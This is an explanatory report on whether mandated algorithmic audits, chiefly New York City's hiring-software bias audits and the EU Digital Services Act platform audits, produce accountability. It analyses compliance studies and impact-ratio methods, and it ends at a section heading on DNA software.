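# Do Legally Required Algorithmic Audits Produce Accountability?

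## What is a legally required algorithmic audit, and what would count as accountability?

An algorithmic audit is an assessment of an algorithmic system, or of a company's compliance with its duties concerning that system, against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible. For example, a bank might decide how far approval rates for men and women may differ, then hire an outside firm to check whether its lending software stays within that limit. Many companies commission audits voluntarily. An audit mandate is a law that requires a company to obtain one, and the company being audited is the auditee.

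Two audit mandates have a published record. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants, and Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Frontier developers, companies that train AI models above a legal computing threshold (10^26 operations in the US state laws), came under an audit law in 2026. That law is too new to have a record, so most of the evidence on whether mandates work comes from hiring software, online platforms and older industries.

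### Audits and their neighbours

Several other activities look like audits, and people often use the words loosely.

In an internal review, a company's own staff examine a system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of how forensic laboratories validate DNA-matching software, notes that some researchers count this as auditing when a separate unit does the work. But the New York and European mandates both require an outside auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits under the Digital Services Act, also bars a firm from auditing a platform's compliance if it has recently checked the same matters for the platform's internal purposes.

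A self-assessment is a company's judgement of itself against a legal standard. The Digital Services Act requires one in addition to an outside audit. Each very large platform must assess the risks its service poses to society at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to change those risks. The outside audit has its own report. According to European Commission guidance, both reports are published so that readers can compare the platform's conclusions about itself with the auditor's.

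A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as whether an AI model can break into a computer network, and produces a score or a description. It becomes part of an audit only when somebody has stated what result would be acceptable and the auditor uses the evaluation to decide whether the company has met that standard. The Commission's regulation treats testing this way, as one of several methods for judging compliance with a particular duty.

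Finally, a regulator's inspection sends public officials into the company with legal powers to demand answers and, usually, to begin a case. An auditor may also have extensive access but can only report its findings. The European Commission calls audits "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators.

### What accountability requires

Most supporters of audit mandates want audits to make companies answer for what their software does, not just to produce reports. Jin and colleagues adopt a definition of auditing from the researcher Abeba Birhane and colleagues that includes "the implicit or explicit objective of accountability". But people often use "accountability" loosely, as general praise for anyone who behaves openly and well.

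Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offered a narrower, testable definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an agency or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition also fits a company with a legal duty to explain itself.

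On this account, transparency alone is not enough, because a company can post a document on its website without anyone in particular having the job of reading, questioning or judging it. The company must also face possible consequences. Some scholars reject this requirement and hold that reporting and debate, or at most a judgement, are enough for accountability. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information. An audit law that ends with a published report could therefore count as accountability under the looser test but not the stricter one. The stricter test is better here because the usual argument for requiring an audit is that it will change what companies do.

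Consequences can be fines, but Bovens also includes bad publicity, a lost career and a blocked decision. The forum that passes judgement can leave another body to impose them. Public audit offices, for instance, can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually leave enforcement to parliament. Most algorithmic auditors are in an even weaker position, because the organisation they audit hires them and can replace them. It makes more sense to see such an auditor as a source of information for the forum, which would be a regulator, a court or the public.

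Five conditions follow from this definition once an auditor stands between the company and the forum.

1. The law covers the right companies. Accountability begins with an obligation, and a company that can stay silent has none.

2. The auditor is independent. Few regulators, and fewer job applicants, can examine the software for themselves. They rely on the auditor to ask the questions they would have asked.

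3. The audit examines what matters. The company has to justify its conduct, and a careful report on a side issue leaves that conduct unexplained.

4. The company or the auditor discloses the findings. A forum cannot judge what it has not seen. A confidential report to a regulator can satisfy this condition as far as the regulator is concerned, though it leaves the public out.

5. Consequences follow. Somebody has the power to act on a bad result, and the company has reason to expect that they will.

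An invented case shows why all five have to hold. A grocery chain uses software to rank applicants for cashier jobs. The software marks down anyone with a long gap in their work history, so parents returning to work rank near the bottom. The law requires a yearly audit. If everything goes well, an outside auditor notices the pattern and reports it, the city's labour agency reads the report, and the agency makes the chain change the ranking.

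Now suppose the chain decides that the law does not apply because a store manager makes the final choice, so no audit takes place. Or an auditor finds the problem but softens the finding to win next year's contract. A more scrupulous auditor might miss the problem by comparing applicants only by race, because the law requires nothing else. The auditor could also report the problem fully, and the chain neither publishes the report nor acts on it. Or the chain publishes the full report and the agency reads it, but the agency has no legal power to act. The parents are no better off in any of these cases, although in all but the first the chain can truthfully say that its software was audited.

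A broken chain can be worse than none because applicants, judges or customers may stop asking questions, believing that someone competent has already asked them. Jin and colleagues call an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system "audit washing."

Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, and regards prevention as part of the purpose of accountability. A company that expects a hostile audit may fix its software beforehand, so the auditor finds little and the regulator punishes nobody. An ineffective law can also lead to few findings and no penalties. A lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is more informative alongside evidence about who obtained audits, who performed them and what they examined.

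### Two mandates with a record

New York's city council passed its law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Such a tool is software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's later rule, this covers only tools whose output is the sole factor, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules conclusions that people reached by other means. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the software vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer must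 ensure it takes place. The city has no list of approved auditors. Its rule disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the impact ratios, which compare how groups of applicants fared. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one.

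The fines can add up because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe about $546,500. The larger gap is that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has confirmed. An employer whose audit points to discrimination may keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary discrimination laws, which a different agency enforces in the city. The public can complain to the department about a missing audit, a missing summary or a missing notice to candidates, according to its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The law does not require employers to send the audit to the city.

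The European mandate covers far fewer companies and requires much more of each. It applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 such services after the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026. Those three are due to comply by January 2027. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot on the list, as Schumacher reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). At least once a year, each company must pay for an audit of its compliance with all its duties under the relevant chapter of the Act and any voluntary codes it has signed. The company chooses the auditor, who may not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, may not stay for more than ten consecutive years and may not accept a fee that depends on the result (*Article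 37 Independent audit*, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter). The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The first 19 services had to have their audit reports by early September 2024, and the first published reports appeared late that year. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover (*Article 74 Fines*, also reproduced by Prighter).

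The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the auditor must first reach a separate conclusion on each duty, with "a high but not absolute level of assurance". One negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to adopt a written plan for them. The company may decline a recommendation, but must then give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

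That exchange is close to the explaining and justifying that Bovens describes, and New York's law has no equivalent. The European law also specifies a forum. Complete reports go to the Commission and a national regulator, while the public version may omit confidential or security-sensitive passages, according to the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*. A negative opinion carries no penalty by itself, and the Commission must establish an infringement before it can impose a fine. In both places, the company normally chooses and pays the auditor, or relies on one that its software vendor has chosen.

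### Laws that rely on self-assessment

Many AI rules require less outside scrutiny than this. In Canada, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's likely effects, before they use software to make or support certain administrative decisions. The department assesses its own system and publishes the results. Higher-risk systems also need a peer review, but the department's answers determine the risk level.

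The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for most of the systems it lists as high-risk, which include hiring software. The provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it conforms. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the rules take full effect.

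If a company sells the same hiring tool in New York and Paris, an outsider has to test it in New York, but only for differences between groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, and nobody has to act on the result. In Paris the company will have to meet a much longer list of requirements, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, but it will usually assess its own compliance. Regulators can still investigate and impose fines under the AI Act, so self-assessment does not rule out accountability. But they will start from the company's own assessment and will have to find any errors in it themselves.

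## How many companies carry out and post the audits the law requires?

Researchers can, with some effort, count the audits that employers have posted under New York City's hiring law. But they have no list of the employers that must post one, because each employer determines for itself whether the law applies to it. Researchers therefore can't directly calculate the rate of compliance.

### A search of 391 employers

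For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for two documents, the summary of the bias audit and the notice telling applicants that software will assess them. The search took place in the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

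The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, notices from 13, and both from only 11. Some employers that shared a software vendor had posted the same report, so there were only 13 distinct reports. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample leaned towards professional jobs and so did not represent the city's employers as a whole. The researchers drew it at random from a pool of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with leading providers of internships. They also added the employers they already knew had posted audits, 14 of which had turned up in an earlier search. If all 14 stayed in the pool, the random draw would have picked about 11 of them, more than half of the 18 that the students found. The headline figure therefore probably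 overstates how likely an ordinary employer of this kind was to have posted an audit.

On the other hand, the students surely missed some documents. They often ran out of time, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. The city's rule requires employers to post the audit summary "in a clear and conspicuous manner" in the employment section of their website, but the students found documents in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions. Privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits were also easy to confuse with the required documents. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. In some apparent notices, companies said that they did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them alone.

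With help from Consumer Reports, the researchers then emailed the employers a survey asking what the students had missed. Only 26 completed it, and two of them supplied audit reports that the search had not found. Two out of 26 is a high error rate for a search that found so few reports, although employers with a report to show had more reason to reply. Twenty-three of the other 24 said the law did not apply to them.

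### How the definition narrowed

The law covers software that substantially assists human discretion, but it does not define how much assistance is substantial. For example, it is unclear whether the law applies when a recruiter glances at a software-generated score before reading a résumé.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules cover software only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. The first draft, in September 2022, also covered scores used to "modify" other conclusions, which could have included a score that only slightly changed a recruiter's opinion of a candidate. The department removed that word in the second draft, in December.

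At a public hearing in January 2023, many speakers focused on the narrower definition, the scope of the audit and the rules on notices, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). The department kept the shorter wording in its final rule that April. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lara Groves and colleagues, who studied the public comments on the rules, highlighted how industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

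One late change, by contrast, extended the rule to more kinds of software. Both drafts had covered only software whose makers had refined it using certain standard methods of testing a statistical model. The final rule dropped that condition but did not revisit the harder question of how much the employer relies on the result.

Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring résumés. When the first bank chooses whom to interview, it gives the score 40% of the weight, and work experience and a recruiter's impression 30% each. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second bank gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so the law does not apply as long as the bank never uses the score to overrule the recruiter. Only the first bank needs an audit, even though the program might treat applicants the same way at both.

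Nobody outside the bank can see these weights, and people inside may not know them either. A manager who looks at a score, a résumé and a cover letter may be unable to say which mattered most. Wright and colleagues found no sign that any vendor sells a tool that removes all human discretion from hiring, so nearly every case requires a judgement about how much the score counted.

The employer makes that judgement first, usually without having to tell anyone. The city can challenge that judgement before a tribunal or a court. But Wright and colleagues describe enforcement as dependent on complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know what software the employer uses or how much weight it carries has little basis for a complaint.

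### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit but cannot treat its absence as a violation without knowing whether the employer had to obtain one. The employer is still either obeying the law or breaking it, but the public cannot tell which.

They list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The right-hand column below applies the city's rules to each.

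| Reason for an empty search | Is the employer within the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated employment decision tool | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law does not cover it | Yes, if its decision is correct |
| It uses a covered tool and does not know about the law | No |
| It uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | No, because the audit must come first |
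| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | No, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notice to applicants by email or post | Yes as to the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Doubtful, because posting must be clear and conspicuous |

The first reason may count as a success for the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers responded by avoiding the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants gain from this depends on how fairly human recruiters treat them. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that gave up its software because of the law from one that is ignoring the law.

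The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Eighteen employers out of 391 is 4.6%. To turn that into a compliance rate, one has to divide by the share of employers that the law covered:

- If it covered all 391, the compliance rate was 4.6%.
- If it covered half of them, the rate was about 9%.
- If it covered a tenth of them, or about 39 employers, the rate was about 46%.
- If it covered only the 18 that posted audits, the rate was 100%.

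No reliable figure exists for how many employers use such tools, let alone how many use them heavily enough to fall under the rule. Companies use hiring software so widely that total compliance is hard to believe, but the search does not rule it out.

The numerator, 18, is uncertain too. The calculation assumes that the students found every report and that all 18 employers had to post one. At least one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. Companies sometimes do more than a law requires, out of caution or to advertise an audit. So the 18 may include employers that had no duty to post an audit, and it may leave out some whose required audits the students missed.

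City officials have had the same problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). When the Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies, they found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A more determined inspector can evidently find violations that a job seeker cannot. But these figures do not establish how many companies across the city comply, partly because the violations are only possible ones.

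### Did more employers post audits later?

The count in 2023 might have been low because employers had only four months to find an auditor in a new industry. The most recent systematic count, however, shows little sign of a later surge. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, checked their results against other researchers' lists, and found 44 audit reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Their total has the same weakness as the Cornell figure, because they could not know how many reports there should have been.

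Gerchick and colleagues' figures on renewals are more useful. An employer that keeps using its tool needs a new audit every year. They had 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Null compliance is a smaller problem here because these organisations had already had their tools audited once, and few of them are likely to have concluded a year later that the law had never applied.

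Still, 13 out of 25 is not a compliance rate of 52%, because software vendors had posted some of the reports, and the law places no duty on them. Some employers may also have stopped using the tool, and a report from the last weeks of 2023 would not have needed a replacement by early November 2024. These reasons are unlikely to explain all 12 missing replacements, which Gerchick and colleagues read as a sign of "mixed adherence" to the yearly requirement. Their count ends a year before the Comptroller's criticism, so it cannot show whether that criticism has led more employers to post audits.

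### A list of names in Europe

The European Commission names each service that needs an audit under the Digital Services Act, so anyone can compare its list with the published reports. All 19 services in the first audit cycle published theirs. In the second cycle, 21 of 23 had done so when Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) reviewed the results in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's journal *Compact*. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not, though both may have published since. A report that appears later than the others may still be lawful, because a company has three months to publish after it receives the audit.

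The European figure of 91% (21 out of 23) is a share of the services that had to publish, while the New York figure of 4.6% is a share of all the employers searched, whether or not the law covered them. The figures therefore don't establish that the European law gets far better compliance. If the New York law covered very few of the employers searched, the true gap could be small.

A large gap in compliance between the two laws seems likely. Official designation could explain it, because a company that the Commission has named cannot plausibly say it thought the law was meant for somebody else, and it knows that others will notice a missing report. The two laws also differ in several other ways that could produce the same gap.

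Company size may partly explain why audits are published more often under the European law than under New York's. Google and Amazon have large legal departments, while a small New York employer may never have heard of the audit law. But size alone does not seem to be enough, since Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That figure is limited evidence, because nobody knows how many of the 500 use a covered tool for jobs in New York. The European list offers a better test because it includes Wikipedia, which published its audit even though the non-profit foundation that runs it has a tiny budget compared with Google's. Being on the list seems to lead organisations with very different resources to publish audits, although every service on it has a huge audience and a reputation to protect.

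The number of companies also differs. The Commission can keep track of 23 services and could contact each one about a late report, but New York has far too many employers for that. This explanation is hard to separate from designation, since the Commission can name the services partly because there are so few. A city could hardly investigate every employer's hiring methods to draw up a similar list.

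Penalties also differ. A European platform with annual turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €60 million. New York's theoretical maximum for one unaudited tool is about $546,500 a year, roughly a hundredth of that. Wright and colleagues add that an employer may fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine, and that an unfavourable audit could help the plaintiff. Such an employer may see less risk in not posting an audit.

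The timing in Europe complicates the case for penalties. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million over its advertising records and verification badges. All 19 services in the first cycle had published their audits about a year earlier. So they complied before anyone had been fined, though the threat of a fine may well have been enough.

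Two laws are too few to separate these explanations, because Europe has the official list, the smaller group of companies and the larger fines, and New York has none of them. A law that named thousands of modest-sized companies and set small fines would be a much better test of whether designation matters. On present evidence, designation is probably one cause of Europe's high publication rate, but how much it contributes is unknown.

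Designation lets an outsider tell that Temu's report was missing. To tell whether a particular New York employer's report is missing, an outsider would first have to learn how the employer uses its software.

New York could close much of this gap without naming every employer. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns information about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both banks in the earlier example would then need an audit. Wright and colleagues also want employers to file their audits in one public place, as do Gerchick and colleagues. That would make the audits easy to count, but it wouldn't show why an employer had filed nothing. The city could require every employer that uses scoring software to file either an audit or a short statement of why it believes it is exempt. An inspector could then check that claim,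 and an employer that used the software and filed neither would be breaking the law.

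## What do hiring-tool bias audits measure, and what do they miss?

In the bias audit that New York City requires, an auditor calculates how often hiring software favours applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the groups. The auditor does not have to examine how the software works, check whether it picks good employees, or find out how it treats older or disabled applicants.

### How the arithmetic works

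The calculation depends on what the software does. For tools that choose which applicants move forward, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires a selection rate for each group, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. For tools that score applicants, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median.

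A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the example, the men's ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. With two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

Combining sex with race or ethnicity can reveal much larger disparities than examining each separately. In a worked example in the city's rule, an invented employer uses software to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, and Asian applicants as a whole have 0.65. But the ratio for Asian women is only 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men.

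Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so even a ratio of 0.33 does not count as failing. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". Whether the ratio is above or below 0.8 does not by itself decide a discrimination case.

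The four-fifths benchmark is unreliable for small groups. In another of the city's worked examples, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, just below the benchmark. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Chance alone can also put a small group below the benchmark. If software selected applicants by coin toss, the rate for a large group would be very close to 50%, but the rate for a group of 12 would be below 40%, and so below four-fifths of the large group's rate, about one time in five.

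For this reason, the city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. This avoids false alarms, but the smallest groups often get no ratio. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, employers had left out 20% of the ratios on these grounds, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Large groups have the opposite problem. If software selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the women's ratio is 0.84, which is above the benchmark even though a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

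Because the law sets no pass mark, some auditors and vendors supply their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but its public summary omitted the number of applicants in each group.

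### What 116 audits reported

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found contain 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The researchers searched employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job advertisements, and then auditors' websites, where one report often led to others. They saved permanent copies because some employers later overwrote their reports. They put all the results into a common format and checked each entry against the original. They did not correct errors in some of the originals, such as a selection rate that did not match the numbers printed beside it.

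They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier reported that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, though their count of nine low ratios out of 386 gives nearly 98%. Both findings can be true because the 53% is a share of whole audits, and an audit needs only one low ratio to be included.

Suppose there are four audits with 23 ratios each, and two of the audits have a single low ratio:

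| Unit counted | Total | Number with a ratio below 0.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratios | 92 | 2 | 2% |
| Sets of ratios (by sex, by race, or combined) | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Whole audits | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Gerchick and colleagues also counted by set and found a low ratio in 23% of sets, so all three published figures can be true. The figures also come from different samples, since Wright and colleagues had only 13 distinct reports, all from 2023.

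None of these figures is the share of tools that discriminate. The figure for whole audits tends to overstate the problem, because an audit with 23 ratios, some of them for very small groups, has many chances to produce a low one by luck. The figure for single ratios tends to understate it, because if software rejects most Black women and treats everyone else alike, 22 of the 23 ratios may look fine.

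All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

Even the ratios are not always comparable. The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, so those auditors must have divided by some other group's rate. This can make results look better. If the software selects 45% of one group and 60% of the most selected group, the correct ratio is 0.75, but comparing the first group with one that has a rate of 50% gives 0.90.

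The reports often lacked basic facts too. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for, which employers are not required to disclose. Reports also often lacked a version number, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, readers could not tell whether the vendor had changed the software. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, rather than from the tool's most recent year of use.

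### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

An auditor can calculate a group's selection rate only if the employer knows who belongs to the group. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The city requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios.

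Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. For any one group, they imagined that all the applicants with missing information belonged to it. The group's true selection rate would be lowest if the software had rejected all of them and highest if it had selected all of them:

selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)

Here "known" is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, "selected" is how many of those the software selected, and "missing" is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Dividing each limit by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

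Suppose 200 applicants are known to belong to a racial group, and the software selected 90 of them. Another 100 applicants did not give their race. The group selected most often has a selection rate of 0.5.

- The reported rate is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, so the reported impact ratio is 0.90.
- The lowest possible rate is 90 ÷ 300 = 0.30, which gives a ratio of 0.60.
- The highest possible rate is 190 ÷ 300 = 0.63, which gives a ratio of 1.27.

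So the software might be treating this group far worse than the audit suggests, or better than any other group. When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8.

That does not mean that 70% of the true ratios were below 0.8. The researchers presented the ranges as a demonstration and acknowledged that the missing applicants were unlikely to come from a single group. When they made the milder assumption that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share of lower limits below 0.8 fell to 28%. In the example, if the group made up 40% of the known applicants, it would also make up 40 of the 100 missing ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.75 and 1.08. Based on earlier research on how employers collect such data, the researchers thought this assumption was also unlikely to hold.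 People who decline to state their race may well differ from those who answer.

Auditors could narrow these ranges without learning anyone's race. The software has already selected or rejected the applicants whose race is unknown, so the employer should know their overall selection rate. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, the extreme range shrinks from 0.60–1.27 to 0.71–1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this rate and publish a range with every ratio, neither of which the law currently requires.

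### Pooled data, invented data and unrealistic cut-offs

An audit on an employer's website may not describe that employer's own hiring, though a job applicant would naturally assume it does. The city lets employers that use the same tool share one audit of their combined data, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but combining the data can hide what happens at any one employer.

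Suppose a hotel chain and a law firm use the same software. At the hotel chain, the software selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. At the law firm, it selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The combined figures are 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so both employers can post an impact ratio of 0.94 for women, even though the law firm's own ratio is 0.40.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. They found identical results in separate reports and concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted some results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The city's rule allows employers to share results in this way, but none of the reports made the sharing clear.

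Some audits used no real applicants. When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the city allows "test data", which can be anything other than records of the tool's actual use. About 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor used a standard random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so they would tend to produce good ratios however the real software behaved. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

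Test data can be useful if the auditor runs it through the real tool, for instance by submitting identical résumés under different names to see whether the scores change. The city requires the summary to describe how the auditor obtained the data, so a careful reader may be able to spot a worthless test. But the rule sets no minimum quality for test data.

The scoring rate has another weakness, because employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score in the top half. The impact ratio for women is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. A gap at the median can also disappear among the top scorers. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole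 range of scores and to state the cut-offs that employers use.

### Age, disability and whether the tool works

The city's rule requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. Auditors may do more, but nearly all the published audits kept to those categories. An employer could therefore post excellent impact ratios while its software rejected everyone over 55. The audit that New York requires would not have measured the bias in the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled, in 2023. As Wright and colleagues note, the software in that case automatically rejected all older applicants.

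Age would be fairly easy to add, at least where employers know applicants' ages. Disability is harder because many applicants do not disclose it, and "disabled" covers people whom software may affect in different ways. A timed test might disadvantage someone who uses a screen reader, while software that analyses speech might misjudge someone with a stammer. A single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide both problems. An auditor would probably need to try the tool with people who have particular disabilities. The city's law deals with disability only through the notice to applicants, which must explain how to request an accommodation if other laws provide for one.

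Impact ratios also don't measure how well the software predicts who will do the job well. Writing about AI screening, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the question for any screening method under civil rights law has always been "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026). Software that picked applicants at random would do well in a New York audit, provided enough people applied. Conversely, a fair test can have a low ratio. A fire department that tests whether applicants can carry heavy equipment will probably select fewer women than men, and federal law allows this if the employer can show that the test is job-related and necessary.

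Before the rule took effect, one comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* already objected that the proposed audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". A low ratio is better understood as a reason to investigate than as proof of bias.

### The case for a narrow audit

The narrow design has advantages. It should be cheap, because the auditor needs only a table of how many people from each group applied and how many the software selected. Broader audits would require access to the software, and auditors have struggled to get even the data for the current ones, according to interviews by Lara Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues cite. A fixed formula also gives the auditor less room to skew the result in favour of the company paying for the audit, and it lets outsiders check the arithmetic.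 Gerchick and colleagues could detect wrong selection rates and improper comparison groups only because the city had specified the calculation.

The formula also matches the one federal agencies have long used to look for adverse impact, so employers and courts already understand it. That connection is weakening. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change projected to take effect in January 2027. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the annual workforce report from which New York borrows its race and sex categories. Neither step would repeal the Civil Rights Act's ban on unjustified adverse impact. New York's formula would survive because it is in the city's rule, though the city might have to write its own list of categories.

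These advantages justify starting with impact ratios, but not most of the gaps in the audits. Several changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend would add little cost, because the employer or vendor should already have the information. Auditors could state the tool's version, how much of the data came from each employer, the cut-off each one used, and how the software treated applicants of unknown race or sex. With these disclosures, a law firm that had contributed 10% of the data could no longer post the hotel chain's good results as its own.

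Other recommendations would cost more. The researchers want audits to cover more groups, including disabled, pregnant and older applicants, and they want auditors to have enough access to test parts of the software separately. They also call for published guidelines on turning results into an overall verdict, and for employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. They admit that many of these changes would be difficult and that even all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough. One reason is that hiring usually involves several tools and people, and testing one tool can miss their combined effect.

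### DNA software and a vaguer standard

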